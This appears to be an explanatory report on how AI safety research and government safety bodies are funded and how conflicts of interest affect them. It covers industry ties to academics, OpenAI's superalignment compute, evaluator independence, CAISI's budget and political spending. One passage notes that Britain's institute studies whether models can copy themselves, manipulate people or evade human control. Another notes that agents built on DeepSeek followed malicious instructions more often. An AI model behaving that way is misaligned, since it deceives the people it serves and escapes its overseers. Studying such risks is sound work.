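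Grants can come with terms that suit the donor. Manifund describes a $5 million safety fund announced in September 2026 by Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce AI training data. The fund pays for researchers' time and for experts from Mercor's platform. Small startups can apply only if they don't sell training data.

A doctoral student who hopes to join a laboratory has reason to choose topics it values and to avoid criticising it. Shares can also give a company influence over people who have left. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back their shares if they criticised it. Altman said that he hadn't known about the clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

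Safety staff who own shares may also lose money if their findings delay a product. A company could pay them only in cash, but unless the cash matched the value of the shares, safety jobs would become less attractive than jobs building more capable models.

### How many researchers have ties to companies

For *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) searched the CVs and websites of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. They looked for grants or awards, at any point in a career, from 14 technology companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Of the 49 professors who had published on AI ethics since 2015, 33 disclosed enough information to be classified. Of those, 19 (58 per cent) had received company funding, and 32 had some tie to the companies when past jobs and doctoral funding were included.

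The first figure is uncertain because 16 professors were unclassified. The share would be 39 per cent if none of them had company funding and 71 per cent if all of them did. Among all the professors working on AI, 48 of the 83 with known funding had received company money, which is also 58 per cent. The companies were funding AI professors heavily, but these figures do not suggest that they singled out ethicists.

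Abdalla and Abdalla compared technology companies with tobacco companies, which funded university research for decades. Internal documents released through lawsuits showed that the tobacco companies' lawyers had rejected proposals that treated smoking as dangerous. Abdalla and Abdalla had no comparable documents for AI and said they could not prove that technology companies meant to influence academics. They argued that researchers adapt their questions to likely funders whether or not anyone intends it.

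*The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) measured industry's share of the people, computing power and results in AI research. About 70 per cent of new AI PhDs took industry jobs in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004, and industry built 96 per cent of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11 per cent in 2010. Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics were getting priced out. Public money has not closed the gap. According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the American government spent $1.5 billion on non-defence academic AI research in 2021, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone.

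Companies directly fund a much smaller share of AI papers than public bodies and nonprofits do. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten leading conferences. Companies had funded 11 per cent of the papers from 2020 and 9 per cent of those from 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, public bodies and nonprofits funded about half. The company figures are minimums because they include only funding that authors acknowledged.

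Gnewuch and Ruas found that 12 per cent of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 per cent of papers with other funding and 2 per cent of papers with no funding. But companies may have chosen stronger researchers and given them more computers, so the difference doesn't show that company money bought influence.

### Who writes about safety, and on what

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five companies with six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and used an OpenAI model to help pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability. The universities wrote 795 of these and the companies 383. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety work than any of the universities. The companies also devoted a larger share of their published work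 to safety, at least 15 per cent compared with at most 13 per cent for the universities.

The companies increasingly wrote about aligning and testing models before release, and left research on bias to the universities. Only 4 per cent of company papers dealt with high-stakes problems that arise when models are in use, such as misinformation, persuasion or mistakes in medicine and finance. Strauss and colleagues blamed commercial incentives, since companies have little reason to publicise harm from their own products.

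However, only 6 per cent of the university papers covered those problems, so company incentives can't fully explain the gap. Lack of data probably matters too. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that the companies that might face regulation control the data that scientists would need to justify it. Strauss and colleagues also left out independent nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research, so their figures miss much of the work that philanthropy pays for.

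Safety has become a mainstream subject. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 34 safety papers at AI conferences in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, more than the number on AI ethics that year. At the four machine learning conferences that publish the most safety research, only 30 of 3,307 safety and ethics papers focused on race. Companies' preference for technical questions might explain this, as might the preferences of large donors such as Coefficient Giving, which focus mostly on catastrophic risks.

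None of these counts measures bias. To measure it, researchers would have to compare the conclusions of company-funded and independent studies of the same question, as they have done in medicine and nutrition. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) cites a review of nutrition research in which studies fully funded by industry were seven times as likely to reach favourable conclusions as those without industry money. A similar study of AI safety would need several groups to test the same model, some paid by its developer and some not, but few outsiders get enough access to run such tests. The study would also miss projects that researchers never started because they expected no funding.

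Readers can allow for a possible bias only if they know about it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that a 2024 article on AI policy did not disclose the company affiliations of five of its 17 authors. One of the five was Meta's vice president for AI research.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

Safety researchers inside a company depend on its leaders for computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this work over those four years.

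OpenAI's promise to alignment was looser than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing the company had secured by July 2023, however much it used later. Suppose OpenAI had secured 1,000 units and gave alignment 200 of them, at 50 a year. If the whole company used 250 units in the first year and doubled its use every year, alignment's share would fall from 20 per cent to 2.5 per cent by the fourth year, and OpenAI would still have kept its promise. It could also have held back most of the 200 units until the last year, or counted computing used by other teams, since the announcement expected many teams to contribute.

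Even so, the team seems to have got far less than it expected. Six people familiar with its work told Kahn that it never received close to 20 per cent. OpenAI reset compute budgets every quarter, and its leaders routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between resets. The team published an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said a lack of chips stalled the team's more ambitious ideas.

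Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and then stopped coming to work. Nobody else on the team had enough standing to argue for its share. One source disagreed and said the shortage had existed from the start.

Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 and moved the remaining members to other teams. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike publicly and described an approach that relied more on testing models in development than on theories about controlling future ones.

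Kahn's sources were anonymous, but they agreed on the main point, and Leike complained under his own name. OpenAI had the chips the team needed but wanted them for other things, whereas MIRI in its early years was short of money. An outside institution with a signed three-year grant would have had a firmer claim to its money, though few donors in 2023 could have funded compute equal to a fifth of OpenAI's.

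### The AI Safety Fund

Companies also pay for safety research by outsiders. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, set up the AI Safety Fund. Jaan Tallinn, Eric Schmidt and two foundations also contributed. The launch announcement, reposted in AI Singapore's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2024), described "over $10 million in initial funding". The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) put the total at $12 million two years later, which is about as much as Anthropic alone spent every eight hours in 2025.

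The fund awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, an average of about $400,000 each across both rounds. That is enough for a small team to build a useful test. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, developed 322 questions that measure how well an AI model can help someone troubleshoot virus experiments. Company money doesn't rule out such research, even though the results could embarrass the fund's backers. But companies need tests like these for their own models, which may be why they were willing to pay.

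At first the Meridian Institute, an outside body, ran the fund. When Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Forum took over. The Forum's six board members all work for AI companies, mostly in policy jobs, so company representatives came to oversee a fund for independent research on their own products. There is no public evidence that they turned down critical proposals, and the second round of grants went ahead under the Forum's management.

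Manifund found no new AI Safety Fund grantees in 2026 and thinks the fund is winding down. The Frontier Model Forum says on its *AI Safety Fund* page that the remaining money, at most about $2.8 million, will go to narrow projects on urgent problems. The four companies could have refilled the fund with less than a day's spending, so it is not ending for lack of money. They may have preferred other programmes, such as Britain's Alignment Project, which three of the four support.

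### How evaluators protect their independence

The evaluators METR and Apollo Research have nearly opposite rules about payment. METR has never accepted funding from AI companies. Donations provide most of its funding, and it refuses any made by employees of frontier companies or at their direction. Its founder, Barnes, once described a looser policy in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, under which METR was open to gifts from laboratory staff as long as they were not senior decision-makers and provided less than half of its funding.

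Apollo Research wants companies to pay the market price for its work. Its policy, *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), bars payment that depends on the results, as well as any other grants or investments from organisations Apollo evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company don't take part in evaluating it.

Apollo's approach resembles accounting, where companies pay their own auditors. Apollo's income can grow with demand for testing, but a client that dislikes a report can hire someone else next time. METR avoids that risk but has to raise donations and compete with AI companies for staff. Barnes wrote that fundraising limited METR's hiring because pay at those companies had soared.

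METR's rule also allows indirect ties. METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences and donors advised by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose original donor is Jaan Tallinn. Eric Schmidt and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic in 2021, but neither is an employee of a frontier company. METR also uses large amounts of free model access from the companies it studies.

The need for access has affected METR's work. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined internal models and unpublished information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Some companies had been able to veto earlier public reports, but none could veto this one. They could still remove non-public information about themselves, and could leave the project silently before approving any of that information for publication.

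METR admitted that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced these terms and made it slower to object to redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness helps readers judge them. Its ban on company money could not have removed this pressure, because the companies could refuse to take part.

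Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that companies pay into a common fund, so that no evaluator relies on a fee from the company it is testing. The Frontier Model Forum would organise the first payments. A compulsory charge would be more secure, because the history of the AI Safety Fund shows how easily companies can let a voluntary fund run down.

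### How funders protect theirs

Funders face a similar problem, because much of their new money may come from AI shares. Manifund reports that Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, or from governments and political parties active in AI policy. This rule will soon exclude Astralis from a large source of funding. Anthropic employees' pledges and the company's match were worth about $70 billion in late November, 700 times what Astralis expects to distribute this year. But the rule would be valuable if Astralis started funding oversight of AI companies, which it is considering.

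Coefficient Giving invests in AI companies but by default gives the shares away. Under a policy it described in October 2026, its own and Good Ventures' stakes in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies go to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. It expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. If a $10 million stake in a security startup grew to $100 million, the malaria charity would get all of it, so Coefficient Giving would have no financial reason to support laws that helped the startup.

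A weaker incentive remains, because Coefficient Giving also funds global health and presumably wants the malaria charity to do well. As Manifund describes it, the default also doesn't cover shares that donors buy for themselves, such as those Moskovitz bought in Anthropic's 2021 round. Personal ties need separate rules, and Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many of its staff are close to people and organisations that benefit from its grants.

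### Working inside a laboratory or outside it

Researchers inside a laboratory can use its compute, unfinished models and data on how customers use the product. They can also get a fault fixed before release, while an outsider may only be able to publish a paper about it afterwards.

Experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) recognised these advantages, though several doubted that companies' research was rigorous or neutral. One policy manager at a nonprofit funded student fellowships at universities for this reason. Another participant thought AI safety researchers were prejudiced against universities because much of the good work had come from elsewhere.

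But insiders can use these advantages only while their managers agree. OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team after less than a year, even though the team had a famous leader and a public promise of compute. Outside institutions can lose donors, but a company can't dissolve them, and it can't decide which of their findings to publish unless they have given it that right in return for access.

Outsiders can also change what companies do. METR developed a prototype for policies under which developers strengthen their safeguards as their models become more capable. Many developers have since adopted policies based on this idea. METR could do this without training a frontier model because the idea depended more on good measurements and the companies' cooperation than on compute.

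The better place to work therefore depends on the question. Companies are the natural place to study how to train a safer frontier model. Outsiders should judge whether the result is safe enough, because employees have managers and colleagues with a stake in the answer, and shares whose value depends on it. Outside scrutiny is still weak. Brundage (2026) argues that AI systems get less rigorous third-party checks than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* supports outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves companies to decide when an assessment is appropriate.

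METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that how much auditing it takes on will depend partly on whether companies are willing to give it access and whether governments require them to.

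## Government safety bodies: budgets, laws and private money

An outside evaluator such as METR can examine an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. A government can pass a law that requires developers to cooperate, which no donor can do. But a public body needs a legislature to fund it, pay rules that let it hire specialists, and politicians who still support it after the next election.

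### Powers, appropriations and pay

A safety body with legal powers can demand a company's test results, examine its models and penalise it for refusing. These powers achieve little unless the body has engineers who understand what the company hands over. They may also come late, since a law can take years to pass and developers release new models every few months.

In the United States, Congress has to pass two laws to fund a public body securely. One authorises the body and sets how much it may receive, and the other appropriates the money. Congress can authorise $100 million and appropriate only $10 million. It can also fund a body that no law has established, as it has done with the AI centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Without a founding law, a commerce secretary can rename or redirect the centre fairly easily.

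Government pay makes it hard to hire AI specialists. The standard American federal scale stops just below $200,000 a year, while Cottier and colleagues assumed median pay of $330,000 for research staff at AI developers. Britain's AI Security Institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, which is high for the civil service but low for the industry. Legislators can make exceptions for specialists but may limit their number. For example, a House bill on the American centre would cap how many "critical technical experts" it could hire, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

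| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre at NIST | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | November 2023, out of a taskforce from that April | Announced in November 2023 | February 2024 |
| Yearly budget | £66 million (about $88 million) in 2025/26, before the increase of October 2026 | $10 million | Part of the European Commission's budget, drawing on its Digital Europe programme |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams | $10 million would pay for about 33 people at $300,000 each, including overheads | More than 125 in 2025 |
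| Powers | Tests unreleased models by agreement with developers | Tests models by agreement with developers | Can demand information, test models and seek their withdrawal. The Commission can fine developers |

The EU AI Office has by far the strongest powers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for OpenAI, based on its 2025 revenue of $13 billion, would be $390 million, more than four times the British institute's yearly budget. But the office still needs people who can test a frontier model. In 2025 the Commission offered about €9 million in contracts for outside technical help with AI safety.

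### The American centre's $10 million

Britain and the United States announced their institutes in the same month, but with different levels of funding. The British government had already given £100 million to the taskforce that became its institute. Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on the American institute in the institute's first budget.

Both institutes changed their names in 2025. The British science secretary, Kyle (2025), told a parliamentary committee that "Security" better described a focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. The U.S. AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the U.S. Department of Commerce described as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence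 in autumn 2026. President Trump had just ordered the federal government to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

CAISI gets a small part of NIST's money. NIST received $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI research and measurement, and $10 million of that $55 million was for CAISI, according to a letter from members of Congress (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026). Several people in Washington have proposed giving CAISI more.

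| Yearly funding for CAISI | Sum |
|---|---|
| Allocation for 2026 | $10 million |
| House committee's bill, for 2027 to 2032 | $20 million |
| President's budget request for 2027 | $28 million |
| Amendment by Representative Jay Obernolte, withdrawn | $100 million |

Few people argued publicly that $10 million was enough. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported. In June the House science committee unanimously backed the bill to put the centre into law. Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the bill, called his own figure of $20 million "insufficient", but withdrew his amendment for $100 million because he thought nobody yet knew the right amount. The committee's chairman also wanted more money but worried that adding it could endanger the bill's later progress.

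Other budget decisions made it harder to increase CAISI's funding. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes a presidential request that would raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. CAISI is funded from the laboratory budget, so the rest of that budget would shrink by almost 16 per cent. House appropriators proposed slightly less for the laboratories than the president had.

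Under the request, NIST would use the extra money to test commercial systems for cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, and to analyse Chinese models. It would also promote the worldwide adoption of American AI and the country's "technological and marketplace dominance". A centre with both jobs could find it awkward to publish serious faults in an American model.

### Did more money buy better testing?

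Britain's larger budget paid for a broader programme. The AI Security Institute studies whether models can help with cyberattacks, copy themselves, manipulate people or evade human control. It also tests companies' safeguards, funds outside research and has released its testing software for anyone to use. Thirty-three people could not do all of this well. Obernolte made the same point about CAISI, saying it would have too many responsibilities for $20 million.

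Despite its funding, the British institute did not quickly get access to models. Politico reported in *Rishi Sunak promised to make AI safe. Big Tech's not playing ball* (2024) that five months after the institute opened, most leading developers had still not let it test their models before release. In August 2024 the American institute, which had roughly a tenth of the British budget, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to models before and after release. Both are American companies and had good reason to cooperate with a government that could regulate them. By the end of 2024 the two institutes had jointly tested new models from both companies.

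In 2025, CAISI published a comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. It found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions. By August 2026 CAISI had stopped publishing such reports and Congress was asking why, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by ABC News. This was CAISI's main problem in 2026, and a shortage of money does not explain it either, because CAISI had about the same budget in 2025.

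CAISI also lost two directors in 2026. The administration hired the first in April and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and the head of NIST then ran the centre as acting director. A bigger appropriation might make the job more attractive, but it would not stop the administration from dismissing a director.

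Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared officials might soften findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, since the White House can propose a larger budget for the centre and influence what it publishes.

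### An international laboratory or inspectorate

Some researchers and politicians want governments to build AI safety institutions together, usually modeled on either CERN or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, lets European countries share machines that few could afford alone. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not secretly making weapons.

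The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimated in *Building CERN for AI* (2025) that an AI laboratory like CERN would cost €30–35 billion in its first three years, shared among European governments, allied countries and companies. That is more than 20 times CERN's yearly budget, which its members divide according to national income. At its late-2026 rate, Anthropic would spend about the same amount on compute in a single year, so a laboratory that had to make the money last three years would have trouble staying at the frontier.

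*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) discusses a cheaper kind of international laboratory that would do only safety research. It could give outside researchers far more compute than a university can. But government funding alone would not solve two problems. The laboratory might draw safety experts away from the companies building the most advanced systems, and it would still need those companies to share their models.

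In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan for €20 billion of investment in very large shared computing centres for AI, and compared the partnership with CERN. The EU already had a political structure for such projects, with a common budget and rules for sharing costs. However, the centres are mainly meant to help European researchers and companies develop AI, and governments have not made a comparable commitment to a joint safety laboratory.

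An inspectorate would cost much less. The IAEA's regular budget, which covers all its work, not only inspections, is a little over €400 million a year. Coefficient Giving alone could afford that on its 2026 plans. But inspectors need a legal right to enter data centres and examine computers, which only the host countries can grant. OpenAI's leaders wrote in May 2023 that the most advanced AI projects would probably need something like the IAEA. Kratsios told the United Nations in September 2025 that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally.

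The IAEA's history suggests that political agreement is the harder part. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. The agency opened in 1957, but most countries accepted full inspections only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. AI inspectors might also have a harder task than nuclear inspectors, because software is easier to copy and hide than uranium. Large data centres are easier to find than software, so many proposals focus on chips.

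A private donor once helped create a new part of the nuclear system. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, offered the IAEA $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett for a reserve of reactor fuel that countries could buy from if a political dispute cut off their supply. The offer required governments to add $100 million and the agency's members to approve the plan. Governments raised the money within three years, but the fuel did not reach the storage site in Kazakhstan until 2019. The gift gave governments a reason to act sooner, but the reserve still needed their votes and Kazakhstan's permission to host it.

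### Private money inside public programmes

Companies and foundations already pay for some of the British government's safety work. The AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, its fund for outside researchers, with £15 million in July 2025, and it has since grown to more than £27 million. Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, said in an article by Greenberg that progress on alignment was too slow and that governments, companies, philanthropists and venture capitalists needed to work on it together.

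The fund combines what its backers could not easily offer alone. The institute's staff can judge technical proposals, Amazon's cloud company provides computing time, and foundations can add cash without hiring more grantmakers. A researcher can apply once for money and computing time instead of approaching each backer.

Manifund lists Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund among the backers, along with OpenAI and Microsoft, but found no published breakdown of what each gave. OpenAI has said it contributed $7.5 million, which would be about a fifth of the total. The British institute therefore tests OpenAI's models while running a fund that OpenAI helps pay for. The grants go to outside researchers, not the institute's testers, so OpenAI could not cut the testing budget by withdrawing. But officials who want the fund to grow have a reason to stay on good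 terms with its corporate backers. METR avoids that pressure by refusing AI companies' money.

Nvidia made a larger commitment in October 2026, of $250 million of compute, an average of $50 million a year. At the rental prices Denain and Wu assumed, $50 million would rent between 1,900 and 3,800 chips for a full year. That many chips could modify and test large models repeatedly, but they are less than 4 per cent of the number in the earlier example of a frontier training run.

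Press reports disagree about who will use the $250 million in computing that Nvidia has pledged for AI safety research in the UK. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) says it is for leading academic laboratories working on AI agents. trend.at's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK* (2026) says the money supports the AI Security Institute. British cloud companies will supply the computing, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026).

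Nvidia does not train the leading frontier models, so it has less to lose than OpenAI or Anthropic if researchers find a fault in one. But it sells chips to the companies that train them and has invested in several. Researchers who built their methods on donated Nvidia chips might want more of them when the five years end. Still, five years is longer than most grants last, and the universities could not have rented this much compute themselves.

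Company resources could exceed public money in Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab. The government promised the lab £100 million in October 2026, Hürriyet Daily News reported. OpenAI and Anthropic could contribute resources worth up to £200 million, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). If they gave the full amount, the companies would supply two-thirds of the total.

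The same budget plan shows how a government can increase safety funding when voters and ministers feel threatened. It gave £415 million, two-thirds of its itemised AI spending, to four security programmes, including a centre that looks for software vulnerabilities (£70 million) and a "National Cyber Shield" (£60 million).

In the United States, Open Philanthropy funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays fellows to work on technology policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. In Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), critics said this gave one funder's worries about catastrophic risk too much influence over AI law. Horizon replied that it did not direct its fellows' work. The programme gave legislators expertise that their own budgets could not buy, and fellows answered to the offices they joined. But if those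 offices had the money to hire their own specialists, there would be no doubt about who had chosen them.

### Spending on the laws that create public bodies

Since 2025, AI companies and investors have spent heavily on American politics, chiefly because of a dispute over who should regulate AI. California and New York have passed laws that require frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act also created an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Many companies want Congress to preempt such state laws, meaning override them with one national law.

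An earlier attempt at preemption failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. A year later Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan were working on a draft that would preempt many state laws, add safety rules for frontier models and write CAISI into law. Because the draft combined these measures, CAISI's legal status could depend on whether Congress agreed to override the states.

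Leading the Future, a group of political committees, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its main committee is a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but is not allowed to coordinate its spending with candidates. Meta has set up its own committees for state elections.

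In November 2025, Leading the Future named its first target, Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. New York's governor still signed an amended version of the act a month later, but the committee's attack on Bores may have shown other legislators that sponsoring such a law could make them targets too.

Anthropic funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a nonprofit led by Republican and Democratic strategists (Anthropic, 2026). The group wants frontier companies to disclose more about their safety practices, and it supports chip export controls and rules against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons. It opposes federal preemption of state AI laws unless Congress passes stronger safeguards than the states have.

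In July Anthropic (2026) gave Public First Action another $20 million. It said that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate, so the $40 million is not directly comparable with a super PAC's budget. The money could still affect elections indirectly. If Public First Action can pay for its public education with Anthropic's money, it can spend more of its other donations on campaigns, within the limits of its legal form.

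Anthropic also wanted governments to check companies' safety claims, fine companies that break the rules, and slow or block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. CAISI could not do this on $10 million a year. Anthropic's two gifts would have funded CAISI for four years, and the money that Leading the Future raised in 2025 would have funded it for more than 12 years.

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of frightening people so that regulation would favour it over smaller competitors. Anthropic says the rules should apply only to companies developing the most powerful models, which would spare most startups. A power to block dangerous models could cost Anthropic a great deal, but a large company can absorb compliance costs more easily than a young rival new to the frontier. Such rules could therefore help Anthropic against some competitors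 and still be good policy.

Not all of the industry's money worked against public safety bodies. OpenAI urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support while OpenAI's president was funding Leading the Future. These positions are compatible, because companies may prefer one federal centre with voluntary tests to 50 states with binding rules. Federal preemption of state laws could increase CAISI's budget while reducing what any government can require of a developer.

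Charity law also gives the industry an advantage in elections. American charities may not support or oppose candidates, and most philanthropic AI safety money sits in charities and foundations. Coefficient Giving's yearly commitments are several times what Leading the Future has raised, but money already in a charity can't fund election campaigns. Safety donors who want to fund campaigns have to use other money and give up the tax deduction. Companies and investors with a commercial interest can use money that was never in a charity.

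### What studies of campaign money can establish

A political committee can make its money look decisive by backing candidates who would have won anyway. Suppose it supports 50 candidates, 40 of them in safe seats. If all 40 win, along with five of the other ten, the committee can announce that 90 per cent of its candidates won, even if it did not change any result.

The cryptocurrency industry's committee Fairshake, which shared a senior adviser with the AI committee Leading the Future, backed 58 candidates in 2024, and 53 of them won. It also spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost by less than 4 percentage points. Trump won the state by 11 points, so Brown might well have lost without Fairshake's spending. Counts of winners in the November 2026 elections can likewise show which candidates the AI committees chose, but not how many results their spending changed.

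Steven Levitt's *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending* (1994) separates the effect of money from the strength of the candidates by comparing House elections in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. Their talents and reputations stayed much the same between elections, while their budgets changed. An extra $100,000, in 1990 dollars, raised a candidate's share of the vote by at most about a third of a percentage point.

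Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reached a similar conclusion in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Across 49 field experiments, campaign contact had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose in general elections. It had more effect in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels. A committee that wants to change who sits in Congress should therefore get more for its money in primaries, and a study of November elections alone would miss the effect of that spending.

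Money may affect legislators more than voters. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of whether donations changed votes in Congress. In three-quarters of them, donations had no statistically significant effect or were associated with votes against the donor's interest. But most of these studies covered ordinary donations, which the law limits to a few thousand dollars. A legislator has more reason to fear a super PAC that can spend $10 million in one district.

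Donations seem to get people meetings. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016) reports an experiment in which Kalla and Broockman worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet local supporters. They randomly chose which offices would learn that the supporters were donors. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to take part when their offices were told. The experiment shows that donations affected access, but not that the meetings changed any law.

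For AI law, researchers could compare legislators with similar districts and voting records to see whether those a committee had attacked or threatened were more likely to support preemption. They would have to account for committees not choosing their targets at random. Even a careful comparison would miss the bills that legislators decided not to introduce after seeing someone else targeted.
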